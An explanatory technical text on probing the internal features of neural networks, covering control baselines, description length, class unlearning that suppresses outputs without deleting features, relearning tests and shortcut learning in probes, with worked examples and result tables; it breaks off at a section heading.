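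In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), the held-out items are rules. Researchers continued training a network on sequences that followed only some of the rules it had learned, then used a probe to test for traces of the deleted rules. They fitted the probe to sequences made with the kept rules and applied it to sequences made with the deleted ones. Both kinds of rule produce the same set of symbols, so the probe already had an output for every right answer. Since the probe never trained on the deleted rules, success would have to come from the network's features. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the features might still contain the symbols in a form the probe had not learned to decode.

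| Experiment | Probe fitted to | Probe tested on | Network's earlier training on the test items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyballa and colleagues | Five kinds of flower | New images of the same flowers | None in the second stage, some related images in ImageNet |
| Saurez and colleagues | Odd months | Even months | Extensive |
| *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* | Six days of the week | The seventh day | Extensive |
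| *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* | Kept rules | Deleted rules | Yes, before the rules were deleted |

### Untrained and raw-input baselines

Suppose a probe identifies a held-out class with 90 per cent accuracy. To find out how much of this training contributed, an experimenter can subtract the accuracy of a probe on the same network with random weights:

gain from training = accuracy on trained features − accuracy on untrained features

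A raw-input baseline replaces the second term with the accuracy of a linear classifier on the input. The two baselines can differ widely. Alain and Bengio found that in a small, untrained convolutional network for MNIST, the probe's error fell from 8 per cent on the pixels to 2 per cent in the later layers. A probe accuracy of 98 per cent after training would therefore be 6 points above the raw-input baseline but no higher than the random-weights baseline.

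Comparisons with raw input also involve different numbers of features. Each ResNet-50 input image has 150,528 values, while the network's last block has 2,048 channels. A probe on the pixels has far more weights to fit, so it may do worse partly because it overfits. Experimenters can reduce both to the same number of features, but the result then depends on the reduction method.

The main objection to the untrained baseline is that it can score about as high as trained features, because a wide enough random layer makes almost any smooth property of the input linearly readable. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) demonstrated this with inputs generated from two hidden numbers. About 100 random features were enough for a linear probe to explain close to 100 per cent of the variance in those numbers, the same as with trained features.

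They propose to run the prediction in reverse as well. If z is the vector of hidden numbers and f the vector of features, they fit the best linear prediction of f from z and compute:

R²_rev = 1 − (average squared error in predicting f) / (total variance of f)

With 1,024 features, the reverse score was about 0.2 for the random network, 0.78 for a trained network and 0.99 for one trained with a penalty on large weights. A probe could read the two numbers equally well from all three networks, but the numbers accounted for only a small part of the variation in the random network's features and nearly all of it in those of the network trained with the penalty. Kutluozen and colleagues also tested six pretrained image transformers, whose features had more structure than a random network's but were far from dominated by the properties tested.

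A low reverse score is not evidence that a network failed to learn a property. If the network has learned a hundred properties, each may account for a small share of the variance. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore also calculate the highest score the features would allow and compare the actual score with it.

The experimenter also needs a retrained baseline to find out which part of the training raised a score. A score below the untrained baseline means that training made the class harder to decode.

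### Random labels and selectivity

A flexible probe can learn a task largely by itself. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave the same kind of probe a second task with random labels. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, which means labelling each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other categories. For the control task, they drew a random category for every word in the vocabulary and used it wherever that word occurred. If "run" drew "adjective", it was an adjective in every sentence. A probe can learn this only by recognising individual words and memorising their labels. They defined:

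selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe on the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Shrinking its hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy on the real task. Dropout, a common way to limit probes, did not reliably help.

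The next table compares linear probes on three sets of features. The untrained network had random weights but received word vectors from the trained ELMo, so the baseline was partly trained.

| Features | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network on ELMo's word vectors | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

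A probe on ELMo's second layer is hardly more accurate than one on the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang argue that the probe on the untrained network relies more on recognising individual words, and that this is harder to do from the second layer, so the probe there has to use something else.

Selectivity can also rise without improvement on the real task. The second layer is less accurate than the first on parts of speech, and its selectivity is higher only because its control accuracy is lower. *Understanding AI from the Inside* treats high selectivity as a sign that the features genuinely encode the property, and low selectivity as inconclusive. But losing information about word identity would also raise selectivity, as long as the features kept the part of speech.

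*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a related objection by questioning the assumption that only the probe can learn random labels. Features that identify each word clearly make the control task easier, so control accuracy depends on the features too. The paper's method, which uses a prompt in place of a separate classifier, scored 74.5 per cent on the control task, 19.8 points below its score on the real one. By that gap, it was less selective than the alternatives, although other tests had indicated the opposite.

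*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that Hewitt and Liang's control task is not a fair comparison. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label. The best way to solve the control task is therefore pure memorisation, which is very different from solving the real task. Hewitt and Liang intended this, since they wanted to know how much a probe could memorise. Their control is less useful if the suspected shortcut is something other than memorisation.

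Researchers can design a control around the suspected shortcut. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether a hidden state from a language model's step-by-step reasoning will produce the right answer when researchers insert it into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control gives all states at the same position the same random label, which a probe can learn only from position. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers studied did better than this second control.

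The control task needs a similar adaptation for held-out image classes. If every photograph gets its own random label, the probe cannot predict the labels of new photographs, however flexible it is, so control accuracy is about chance and selectivity is just accuracy minus chance. The random labels have to be assigned by a feature that recurs in both the training and test images. With handwritten digits, for example, an experimenter could give each writer a random label to test how well the probe can recognise handwriting.

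A network may fail on new cases even when a probe scores far higher on real labels than on shuffled ones. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026) trained language models on nouns that were each paired with one of ten shapes. A probe recovered the right shape for 99.2 per cent of the training nouns, against 11.5 per cent with shuffled labels. The models did no better than chance when they had to extend the pattern to new nouns.

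### Description length

Accuracy also doesn't measure how hard it was for the probe to reach its score. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, propose measuring this as the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the features. If a probe gives the right label a probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits.

In their online code, sender and receiver start without a trained probe, so each label in the first block costs log₂ K bits for K classes. Both then fit the same probe to that block and use it to encode the next one, refit it to everything sent so far, and continue. With n₁ labels in the first block, the total is:

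L = n₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(y_i)

The sum covers all later labels, and each probability comes from the probe fitted to the preceding blocks. If the features make the class obvious, the probe predicts accurately after a few examples and the code is short.

For example, suppose a probe trains on 16 labeled examples from two classes. After training on all 16, it reaches perfect accuracy with either of two feature sets, A and B, but it learns more quickly from A.

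| Labels sent | Probability of the right label, A | Bits, A | Probability of the right label, B | Bits, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 4 | 0.50 | 4.0 | 0.50 | 4.0 |
| Next 4 | 0.90 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 4.0 |
| Last 8 | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 5.9 |
| Total | | 5.2 | | 13.9 |

A second method, the variational code, counts the probe's weights explicitly. It adds the cost of sending the weights to the cost of sending the labels:

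L = KL(β‖α) − E_β[Σ log₂ p(y_i)]

Here α is a distribution over the weights agreed in advance, β is the distribution after fitting, and KL measures how much β differs from α. A probe that needs many precise weights has a long code even if its predictions are perfect.

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech test with a probe that had two hidden layers. On ELMo's word vectors, the probe's accuracy was 96.3 per cent for the random labels and 93.7 per cent for the real ones, so selectivity was negative. But the online code was 302 kilobits long for the random labels and 173 for the real ones. After the variational method removed unnecessary units from the probe, 33 and 49 units remained in its last two layers for the real task, and 214 and 137 for the random one. Eight of ten probe designs were more accurate on the random labels, but the code for the random labels was longer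 in all ten.

They also compared ELMo with a version that kept its word vectors but had random weights in the layers above. The labels are the same for both networks, so this comparison avoids the objection that random labels are an unnatural task. The table shows results for the first layer above the word vectors.

| Task | Accuracy, trained | Accuracy, random weights | Online code, trained | Online code, random weights |
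|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.8% | 95.7% | 192 kbit | 294 kbit |
| Type of phrase | 86.4% | 77.6% | 570 kbit | 1,081 kbit |
| Relation between two nouns | 75.2% | 69.1% | 8.8 kbit | 11.8 kbit |

For parts of speech, a 2-point difference in accuracy corresponds to a 50% longer code. Code length is therefore useful when a strong untrained baseline leaves little room for accuracy to improve.

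Description length still depends on the experimenter's choices, such as the type of probe, the size of the blocks and the distribution α. Voita and Titov found that their two codes usually agreed, but they disagreed for ELMo's second layer on the task of deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing. The variational code was slightly longer for the trained network than for the random one (56.8 against 54.3 kilobits), while the online code was shorter for the trained network (55 against 65 kilobits).

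The online code adds a practical check for a held-out class because it records how the probe performs with few labelled examples as well as with many. If a probe needs thousands of images to recognise the class, it is learning much of the distinction from the labels. If it needs only ten, and a probe on the untrained network needs thousands, that is much stronger evidence that training on the other classes produced features that suit the new one.

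## Classes removed from the output but not from the features

A network passes the usual test of class unlearning if its accuracy on the removed class falls to about zero while its accuracy on the other classes stays high. An engineer can meet both conditions by editing a few numbers in the final layer, without changing the features the network learned from images of the removed class.

### Passing the test with one bias or one row

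This example uses the arrangement that neural collapse produces for three classes, with class means at A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.866) and C = (−0.5, −0.866). Each class's row of output weights equals its class mean, and all biases are zero. The table gives the logits for A, B and C, in that order, for an image whose features equal each class mean.

| Change to the final layer | Image of A | Image of B | Image of C |
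|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (−0.5, 1, −0.5) | (−0.5, −0.5, 1) |
| Bias of A lowered by 2 | (−1, −0.5, −0.5) | (−2.5, 1, −0.5) | (−2.5, −0.5, 1) |
| Row of A reversed to (−1, 0) | (−1, −0.5, −0.5) | (0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0.5, −0.5, 1) |

Either change reduces accuracy on A from 100 per cent to 0 and leaves it at 100 per cent on B and C. The features are identical in all three rows of the table, so a new linear probe would still classify every image of A correctly.

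Lowering the bias of A cannot make a correct answer of B or C wrong, because it only lowers A's score. It can also correct images of B that the network had mistaken for A. Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), in *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions*, tested an extreme version called logit masking, which blocks the removed class's output whenever the network is used. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, masking one class raised accuracy on the other nine from 84.8 to 86.8 per cent, compared with 86.0 per cent for a network retrained without the class. By the usual test, logit masking therefore did slightly better than retraining, although it left every feature unchanged.

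### How training turns a class row

Most unlearning methods train the network further, so they could change either the features or the final layer. Suppose an engineer randomly relabels the images of A as B or C. In the example, the network gives an image of A the probabilities 0.691, 0.154 and 0.154, and the average targets are 0, 0.5 and 0.5. The output minus the target is 0.691 for A and −0.346 for each of the others. Training moves the final layer's row for A away from the features of these images and the other two rows towards them. It also pushes the features away from the mean of A, because the derivative of the loss with respect to the features is (1.04, 0).

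Gao and colleagues worked out where the final layer's rows end up if the features stay fixed. They analysed NegGrad, which raises the loss on the removed class while lowering it on the others, and assumed neural collapse and a penalty on large weights. The removed class's row then points in exactly the opposite direction from its class mean, and the other rows tilt towards that mean. This proves that changing the final layer alone can bring accuracy on the removed class to zero. Because the proof assumes fixed features, it does not show whether training leaves them unchanged.

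They also ran seven unlearning methods on a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, changing only the final layer. Accuracy on the removed class was at most 0.01 per cent with every method, and accuracy on the other nine stayed between 93.1 and 94.5 per cent, against 94.0 per cent originally. One of the methods trained the final layer on only the other nine classes. Its success is consistent with the fact that when a class has no examples, the gradients only push its output down.

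When the methods could change the whole network, the removed class's row in the final layer no longer aligned with its class mean, while the other rows stayed aligned with theirs. This misalignment alone doesn't show whether the row or the mean moved. A run that removed airplanes with random labels gives better evidence that most of the change was in the final layer. The network's accuracy on airplanes fell to nearly zero within the first few updates, but a probe's accuracy hardly changed throughout the run.

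### Comparing a probe with the retrained baseline

The next table shows Gao and colleagues' results for full-network unlearning with a ResNet-18. They removed one class at a time and averaged the test accuracies over ten choices of class for CIFAR-10 and five for CIFAR-100.

| Network | What the method does | Output accuracy on the removed class, CIFAR-10 | Probe accuracy on it, CIFAR-10 | Probe accuracy on it, CIFAR-100 |
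|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 94.0% | 94.0% | 75.0% |
| Retrained without the class | – | 0% | 77.4% | 85.2% |
| Random labels | Relabels the class's images at random | 0% | 92.5% | 79.0% |
| SalUn | Changes only the weights most important to the class | 0% | 92.6% | 77.8% |
| UNSIR | Damages the network with noise, then repairs it on the other classes | 0.5% | 85.3% | 73.6% |
| SCRUB | Imitates the original network except on the removed class | 0% | 74.8% | 72.4% |
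| NegGrad+ | Raises the loss on the class and lowers it on the others | 0% | 67.1% | 67.2% |
| SVD | Suppresses feature directions specific to the class | 0% | 61.8% | 67.0% |

On CIFAR-10, the probes recovered 62 to 93 per cent of a class that the networks almost never named. Guessing would give 10 per cent, so all six methods might seem to have left knowledge of the class behind. But the retrained network scored 77 per cent without any training on the class. A network that has learned to distinguish cats from horses and trucks from ships has features that also help a probe to pick out dogs. The comparison that isolates the original training on the removed class is therefore:

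excess recovery = probe accuracy after unlearning − probe accuracy after retraining without the class

On CIFAR-10, the excess is about 15 points for both random labels and SalUn, and 8 points for UNSIR. It is negative for SCRUB, NegGrad+ and SVD. On CIFAR-100, it is negative for all six methods.

The CIFAR-100 baseline is odd, however, because the probe did better on the retrained network than on the original, which had trained on the class. Each class has only 100 test images, and scores varied widely between classes. The probe may also have assigned too many images to the new class. On the retrained network, it classified 74.1 per cent of the other classes' images correctly, compared with 76.0 per cent for the network's own output.

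The baseline was lower when Gao and colleagues removed several related classes together. With ten CIFAR-100 classes removed, drawn from two groups of similar classes, the retrained network's probe score was 60.9 per cent, and the six methods scored from 62.3 to 74.1 per cent. With 20 classes removed from Tiny ImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes, the baseline was 30.4 per cent and the methods scored at least 54.7 per cent. One likely reason is that removing a class's close relatives leaves fewer classes that can train useful features for it. But some methods had not fully suppressed these larger groups. After SVD, the network's own output was still correct for more than half of the removed images in both cases.

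Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, found larger gaps in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 after removing one class.

| Network | Output accuracy on the removed class | Probe accuracy on it | Output accuracy on the other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 98.2% | 98.4% |
| Retrained without the class | 0% | 45.1% | 98.7% |
| SCRUB | 0% | 46.0% | 99.0% |
| Boundary Shrink | 13.6% | 49.4% | 84.3% |
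| UNSIR | 0% | 54.2% | 27.6% |
| SSD | 0% | 70.2% | 97.4% |
| POUR-D | 0.02% | 70.2% | 96.9% |
| Amnesiac | 0% | 74.7% | 97.9% |
| POUR-P | 0% | 83.4% | 98.4% |

SSD weakens the connections most important to the removed class, and Amnesiac relabels its images. The two POUR methods aim to change the features as well as the output, yet POUR-P had the highest probe score. All four methods scored 25 to 38 points above the baseline on the probe while keeping good accuracy on the other classes. UNSIR scored 9 points above the baseline, but this result means less because the method ruined accuracy on the other classes.

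Both studies used a ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, but their retrained baselines were 77 and 45 per cent. Gao and colleagues averaged over all ten classes, trained their networks from scratch and used test images. Yong and colleagues started from weights trained on CIFAR-100 and measured the probe on the forget set, which they define as part of the training data. The original network had trained on those images, so some of the excess could be memory of particular photographs. Yong and colleagues also trained the probe for only ten passes at a low learning rate, which may have been too little training for classes that are separable but poorly clustered. A retrained baseline is therefore useful only if it is measured with the same classes, images and probe as the unlearned network. In both studies, SCRUB was close to that study's own baseline.

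### Tying each class row to its class mean

Gao and colleagues prevent the final layer from turning away from the removed class's features. At the start of each pass through the data, they compute the mean features of every class, including the one to be removed. They subtract the overall mean, scale the results to length 1 and use them as the final layer's class rows. These rows stay fixed for the rest of the pass while the unlearning method trains the earlier layers, so the method can lower the removed class's output only by changing the features.

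| Method on CIFAR-10, one class removed | Output accuracy on it, tied rows | Probe accuracy, ordinary rows | Probe accuracy, tied rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 80.7% | 92.5% | 85.7% |
| SalUn | 78.1% | 92.6% | 84.7% |
| NegGrad+ | 54.5% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| SCRUB | 33.8% | 74.8% | 60.7% |
| UNSIR | 12.9% | 85.3% | 31.2% |

The change lowered the probe score for four of the five methods, and accuracy on the other classes was between 91.8 and 94.3 per cent. Gao and colleagues write that the tied methods consistently scored below the retrained baseline. But in their CIFAR-10 results, random labels and SalUn did not score below it, and both stayed above 77 per cent.

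None of the tied networks passes the usual test, because they still recognise the removed class at the output. Computing the class mean requires labelled images of the class, so the tied final layer is itself a kind of probe, and the failure is less serious than it seems. An engineer could also delete the removed class's row afterwards, which would reduce output accuracy on that class to zero.

UNSIR's 31 per cent is far below the baseline, and whether that is desirable depends on the aim of unlearning. If the aim is to produce the network that would have existed without the class, scores of 31 and 93 per cent are both wrong, because that network would score 77. If the aim is to make the class hard to recover, a lower score is better. Gao and colleagues accept the second aim and suggest that methods could outperform retraining, while somewhat degrading features that the other classes share.

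### Negative biases and removed directions

Hatami and colleagues looked for suppression in the class biases. In a five-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10, several methods for removing the cat class made the "cat" bias strongly negative. When they changed only the final-layer bias of a removed class, lowering it by hand, accuracy on that class dropped greatly.

A large negative bias does not by itself show whether unlearning succeeded, because retraining without a class's examples would also lower the bias of its output unit. A bias near zero is also inconclusive, because reversing the sign of the class's row of output weights suppresses the class without changing any bias.

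Their own method, DAMP, edits the network's weights directly, without gradient descent. It divides the network into five stages and computes each class's mean features at every stage. It then removes from the forgotten class's mean whatever a combination of the other means can reproduce. For example, if two retained classes have means (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) and the forgotten class has (1, 1, 2), the remainder is (0, 0, 2). With q as this remainder scaled to length 1, DAMP changes the next layer's weights W to:

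W′ = W(I − αqqᵀ)

If α is 1, the next layer ignores the third feature. DAMP sets α = (2a − 1) × ℓ/5 at stage ℓ, where a is a probe's accuracy at distinguishing the forgotten class from the rest. If a is below 0.5, α is zero. With a probe accuracy of 90 per cent, α would be 0.16 at the first stage and 0.8 at the last, so the method changes the early layers little, because many classes share their features.

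On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 edited this way had zero accuracy on the removed class and 86.2 per cent on the others, almost the same as after retraining. Hatami and colleagues also report that the distances between its classes' features were closer to a retrained network's than those most earlier methods produced. The method worked less well when they removed 5 per cent of the Tiny ImageNet classes from the five-layer network. Accuracy on the remaining classes was 34.7 per cent, compared with 54.7 per cent after retraining.

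DAMP leaves biases unchanged by design, so the absence of a bias shift is not evidence that it avoids suppression. In a ResNet-18, its strongest edit is also to the final layer, which follows the last stage, so that edit could still cause some of the drop to zero accuracy.

### Putting the original features back

In *Suppression or Deletion* (2026), Jang, Lee and colleagues tried to revive a removed class by copying features from the original network. They used a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a very large collection of photographs, and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 or ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

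They described the activations at a middle layer with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large set. For CIFAR-10 they chose the 20 features most specific to birds. Removing these from the original network lowered its accuracy on birds by at least 95 points and hardly affected the other classes. They then changed each of the 20 in the unlearned network according to:

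new value = unlearned value + 10 × (original value − unlearned value)

The remaining layers processed the result, and the researchers counted how often the network now predicted "bird". They took frequent "bird" predictions as a sign that unlearning had suppressed the class without deleting it.

Jang and colleagues compared 12 methods, most of which gave high restoration scores. Networks unlearned with random labels went from 0 to 100 per cent at all three layers tested. EU-K, which resets some layers, stayed at 0 on both datasets, which Jang and colleagues count as effective deletion. But the retrained network, also among the 12, went from 0 to between 95.7 and 99.6 per cent, so its score on birds was almost the same as that of methods that supposedly only hid them.

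Jang and colleagues attribute this to pretraining. Their retrained network started from the ImageNet-21K weights, so it probably already had features for birds, although it had never trained on CIFAR-10's birds. That cannot be the whole explanation, because nothing in retraining linked those features to the "bird" output. The network could also be choosing "bird" by elimination. Features enlarged tenfold are far from anything in the training data and could lower the other nine logits until the unused output has the highest one. Injecting random features of the same size would test this.

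A score of 0 is ambiguous too. If unlearning doesn't change the features at the tested layer, the original and unlearned values are equal, so the formula adds nothing to the score. A method that lowers only the final bias would therefore look like perfect deletion. EU-K's result could also mean that its reset layers no longer respond to bird features, though earlier layers may still produce them. Jang and colleagues warn that sparse autoencoders can find features even in networks with random weights.

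### Matching a network that never learned the class

A stricter output test checks whether the unlearned network reproduces every logit of a network retrained without the forgotten data. *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024) calls this oracle matching, with the retrained network as the oracle. Gradient descent minimises the squared difference between the two networks' logits on both forgotten and retained examples. Unlearning is unnecessary if the oracle is already available, so in practice the method estimates the oracle's logits from how the training data affect the outputs.

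Even a perfect match leaves the features undetermined. Yong and colleagues prove this with a vector z₀ that the final layer ignores, so that Wz₀ = 0. Adding z₀ to the features of every image of the removed class changes no logit:

W(h + z₀) + b = Wh + b

If a network has more features than classes, the features can always change in some way that leaves every output the same. For example, suppose the final layer gives the third of three features a weight of zero for every class. That feature could be 5 for the removed class and 0 for all others. The outputs would still match the oracle's, but a probe on the features could identify the removed class perfectly.

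*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) tests whether this matters in practice by training networks on the forgotten data again. The researchers first took an MNIST network that had learned certain digits and trained it to match the outputs of one that had never learned them. It still relearned those digits faster than the other network learned them for the first time.

Experiments with language models gave essentially the same result. These included a second student, which started from random weights and imitated the same oracle. The student that had learned the forgotten material relearned it much faster than both the random student and the oracle. Both students imitated the same outputs, so the difference between them came from what the first student's starting weights had retained.

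Relearning can therefore detect traces that a linear probe on the last layer would miss, such as information in earlier layers or in a nonlinear form. The random student also suggests distilling an unlearned network into a new one as a remedy, but the omitted-3 experiment is a reason for caution. If the engineer has only lowered a class bias, the teacher's soft targets still rank images by how much they resemble the removed class. A new student could learn that ranking, and a bias correction could then restore the class.

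### When relearning speed misleads

Yong and colleagues retrained several of their CIFAR-10 networks on five images of the removed class and counted the passes needed to reach 90 per cent accuracy on that class's test images.

| Network | Runs that reached 90% | Passes needed | Accuracy on the other classes at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the class | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
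| SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
| POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | – | – |

Relearning tests of SSD and POUR-D support the probe results. Networks treated with either method had probe scores well above the baseline, relearned the removed classes faster than the retrained networks did, and kept more of their accuracy on other classes.

SCRUB relearned the removed class fastest, although its probe score was almost the same as the retrained network's. But its accuracy on the other classes had fallen to zero, which would happen if it labelled every image with the removed class, and training on five images of a single class rewards doing so. By contrast, a probe recovered 75 per cent of the class from Amnesiac's features, yet the network did not relearn the class within the time allowed.

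Relearning speed also depends on how strongly the final layer suppresses the class. In the three-class example, suppose an engineer lowers the bias of A and then trains only the final layer on images of A, with a step size of 0.1. The network recognises A again after three steps if the bias was lowered by 2, but takes more than 60 steps if it was lowered by 20, although the features are identical in both cases.

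## Whether the network uses what a probe finds

A probe may recognise a class that an unlearned network never predicts, even if the network's output does not depend on what the probe finds. The probe is also a classifier, so it may be relying on a shortcut instead of recognising the class itself.

### Shortcuts in probes

Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether a network's features distinguish foxes from dogs, but every fox in the probe's training photographs stands in snow. The probe may learn to detect snow instead. It would still score well on test photographs from the same collection, and untrained baselines and random-label controls could easily fail to reveal this.

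Researchers studied this problem in 2026 by training classifiers on data in which two cues always occurred together. In one case, class X consisted of Spanish passages containing computer code, and class Y of ordinary English prose. A classifier could learn to separate the classes by language or by the presence of code, so the researchers tested it on the two combinations missing from the training data, Spanish without code and English with code.

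| | Contains code | Prose only |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Training, class X | Test |
| English | Test | Training, class Y |

A classifier that follows language labels Spanish prose X and English code Y. One that follows code does the opposite.

The researchers measured the preference in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of one class divided by that of the other. Suppose the log-odds of X over Y are 3 for Spanish prose and −5 for English code. The classifier then favours language by 3 on the first and 5 on the second, an average of 4. A classifier that always gave X log-odds of 4 would favour language by 4 on Spanish prose and code by 4 on English code, which averages to zero. Averaging over both combinations therefore separates a preference for a cue from a preference for a label. This mattered because, when two cues were about equally strong, some 40 per cent of fine-tuning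 runs produced a classifier that gave nearly every passage the same label.

The experiments covered 37 cues in 663 pairs and mostly used Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. The researchers compared three classifiers: the whole model fine-tuned to answer X or Y, a linear probe on activations averaged over the passage, and a linear probe on the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers.

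The study gave each cue a single number for its strength and used the difference between two strengths to predict which cue a classifier would follow. For pairs of cues not used to calculate the strengths, the prediction was right 92.4 per cent of the time for fine-tuning and 96.5 per cent for probing. Language was one of the strongest cues. Lying and agreeing with a user's false claims were among the weakest, so a probe meant to detect lies could easily learn some other cue that happened to coincide with lying in its training data.

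A short calculation shows why a probe on averaged activations prefers some cues. Suppose Spanish adds a vector a to the average activations m and English subtracts it, while code adds b and prose subtracts it. The two training classes then have means m + a + b and m − a − b. A simple probe scores each passage by its position along the line between these means. Spanish prose lies at m + a − b, so its score relative to the midpoint is:

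(a − b)·(a + b) = |a|² − |b|²

The probe follows language if language changes the activations more than code does. The measured strengths fitted the calculation well for this probe but much less closely for fine-tuning. The two rankings of cues correlated at only 0.63. The probe at the last token agreed better with fine-tuning.

Naming the intended cue in the prompt usually moved the fine-tuned model towards it but hardly affected the averaged probe. A probe can therefore follow one cue while the same model, fine-tuned on the same passages, follows another.

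Adding one missing combination to the training data, labelled by the weaker cue, made classifiers follow that cue on the other missing combination in 69 per cent of pairs. This usually failed when the other cue was much stronger.

These results are preliminary. Another language model wrote most of the passages, and AI systems did much of the work, with no detailed review of their code. The researchers thought it more likely than not that at least one of their conclusions was wrong, but were about 80 per cent confident in the overall picture.

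### A language model that keeps information it does not use

Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux (2025), in *Supervised and Unsupervised Probing of Shortcut Learning*, compared probes with a network's own answers. They fine-tuned the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using sentence pairs from a large collection called MNLI. Models trained on MNLI often label the second sentence as following from the first if all its words appear in the first. This shortcut fails for "The doctor thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the doctor". The HANS test set consists of pairs designed to expose such shortcuts.

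They fitted a supervised probe to labelled examples from each dataset. They also used an unsupervised method that turns each sentence pair into two opposite statements, one saying that the second sentence follows from the first and one saying that it does not. The method then looks for a direction in the features that gives the two statements opposite truth values. The table shows accuracy at the second-to-last layer, and guessing would give 50 per cent.

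| Fine-tuning data | Supervised probe, MNLI | Supervised probe, HANS | Unsupervised probe, MNLI | Unsupervised probe, HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 61% | Just over 50% | Just over 50% |
| 100 MNLI pairs | 58% | 68% | 53% | 51% |
| 8,000 MNLI pairs | 73% | 58% | 70% | About 50% |
| 16,000 MNLI pairs | 86% | 72% | 65% | About 50% |
| 8,000 MNLI and 8,000 HANS pairs | 83% | 83% | 84% | 62% |

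After BERT was trained on 16,000 MNLI pairs, its own answers on HANS were still close to chance, although the supervised probe was right 72 per cent of the time. Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux conclude that BERT kept relevant information that it did not use in its answers.

The 72 per cent score does not show that fine-tuning supplied this information. BERT scored 61 per cent before fine-tuning and 68 per cent after only 100 examples, and individual runs with 16,000 examples ranged from 66 to 75 per cent. The probe trained on HANS labels, so it may have learned part of the distinction itself or found a regularity specific to HANS.

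The unsupervised probe's failure on HANS fits this explanation but is weak evidence for it, because the probe can miss information that a linear classifier can detect. Even after BERT had trained on HANS, the unsupervised probe scored only 62 per cent, while the supervised one scored 83 per cent.

BERT's own poor answers on HANS are better evidence that it relies on shortcuts than the gap between the supervised probe's scores on MNLI and HANS. The gap shows which distinctions are easier to decode, though Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux also treat it as a measure of how much BERT relies on shortcuts.

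### Comparing the directions of two probes

In *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, Singh (2026) looked for a sign that a decodable shortcut would affect a model's answers. Singh fine-tuned two small language models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. One shortcut put negative reviews in capitals and positive ones in lower case. Another put "Speaker 1:" before positive reviews and "Speaker 2:" before negative ones. A third experiment used a shortcut that occurs naturally in MNLI, the words shared by the two sentences in a pair.

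At each layer, Singh fitted one probe for the correct label and another for the shortcut. If w_c and w_s are their weight vectors, the measure of "entanglement" is:

|w_c·w_s| / (|w_c| |w_s|)

The measure is the absolute cosine of the angle between the two directions. It is 0 if they are at right angles and 1 if they lie along the same line. A low value is supposed to mean that the shortcut is present but has little influence on the output.

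When capitals matched the label in 99 per cent of the training data, Llama's accuracy on ordinary reviews fell from 93.2 to 49.0 per cent, and Gemma's fell from 91.8 to 60.2 per cent. Entanglement in the deep layers rose early and stayed high. The speaker labels were also easy to decode, but entanglement stayed low, and Gemma still classified 84.2 per cent of ordinary reviews correctly.

Llama's results are a problem for this explanation. With the speaker labels, it was about 30 points less accurate on ordinary reviews than on reviews with the shortcut, although the final entanglement in a separate run was only 0.007. With shared words in MNLI, the gap was about 15 points, even though entanglement was more than 0.1. Low entanglement therefore doesn't guarantee that a model ignores the shortcut.

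The measure also compares two probes with each other, not with the model's final layer. For the film reviews, only 100 examples were available for fitting and testing the probes, far fewer than the number of features in either model, so many different directions could have separated the examples.

Singh then penalized entanglement during training. The models in this comparison were trained on 10,000 examples, while the film-review probing experiments used 2,000, so the starting accuracies differ from those above.

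| Shortcut in 99% of training data | Model | Accuracy without the shortcut's help, ordinary training | Accuracy with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Llama | 69.6% | 79.6% |
| Capitals | Gemma | 61.2% | 71.2% |
| Shared words | Llama | 80.2% | 90.2% |
| Shared words | Gemma | 81.3% | 91.3% |

The penalty made no meaningful difference with the speaker labels. The other results suggest that reducing entanglement can help, but all four gains are exactly 10.0 points, which is odd for separate training runs. Singh used a single random seed, so these results need replication.

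### Removing a direction

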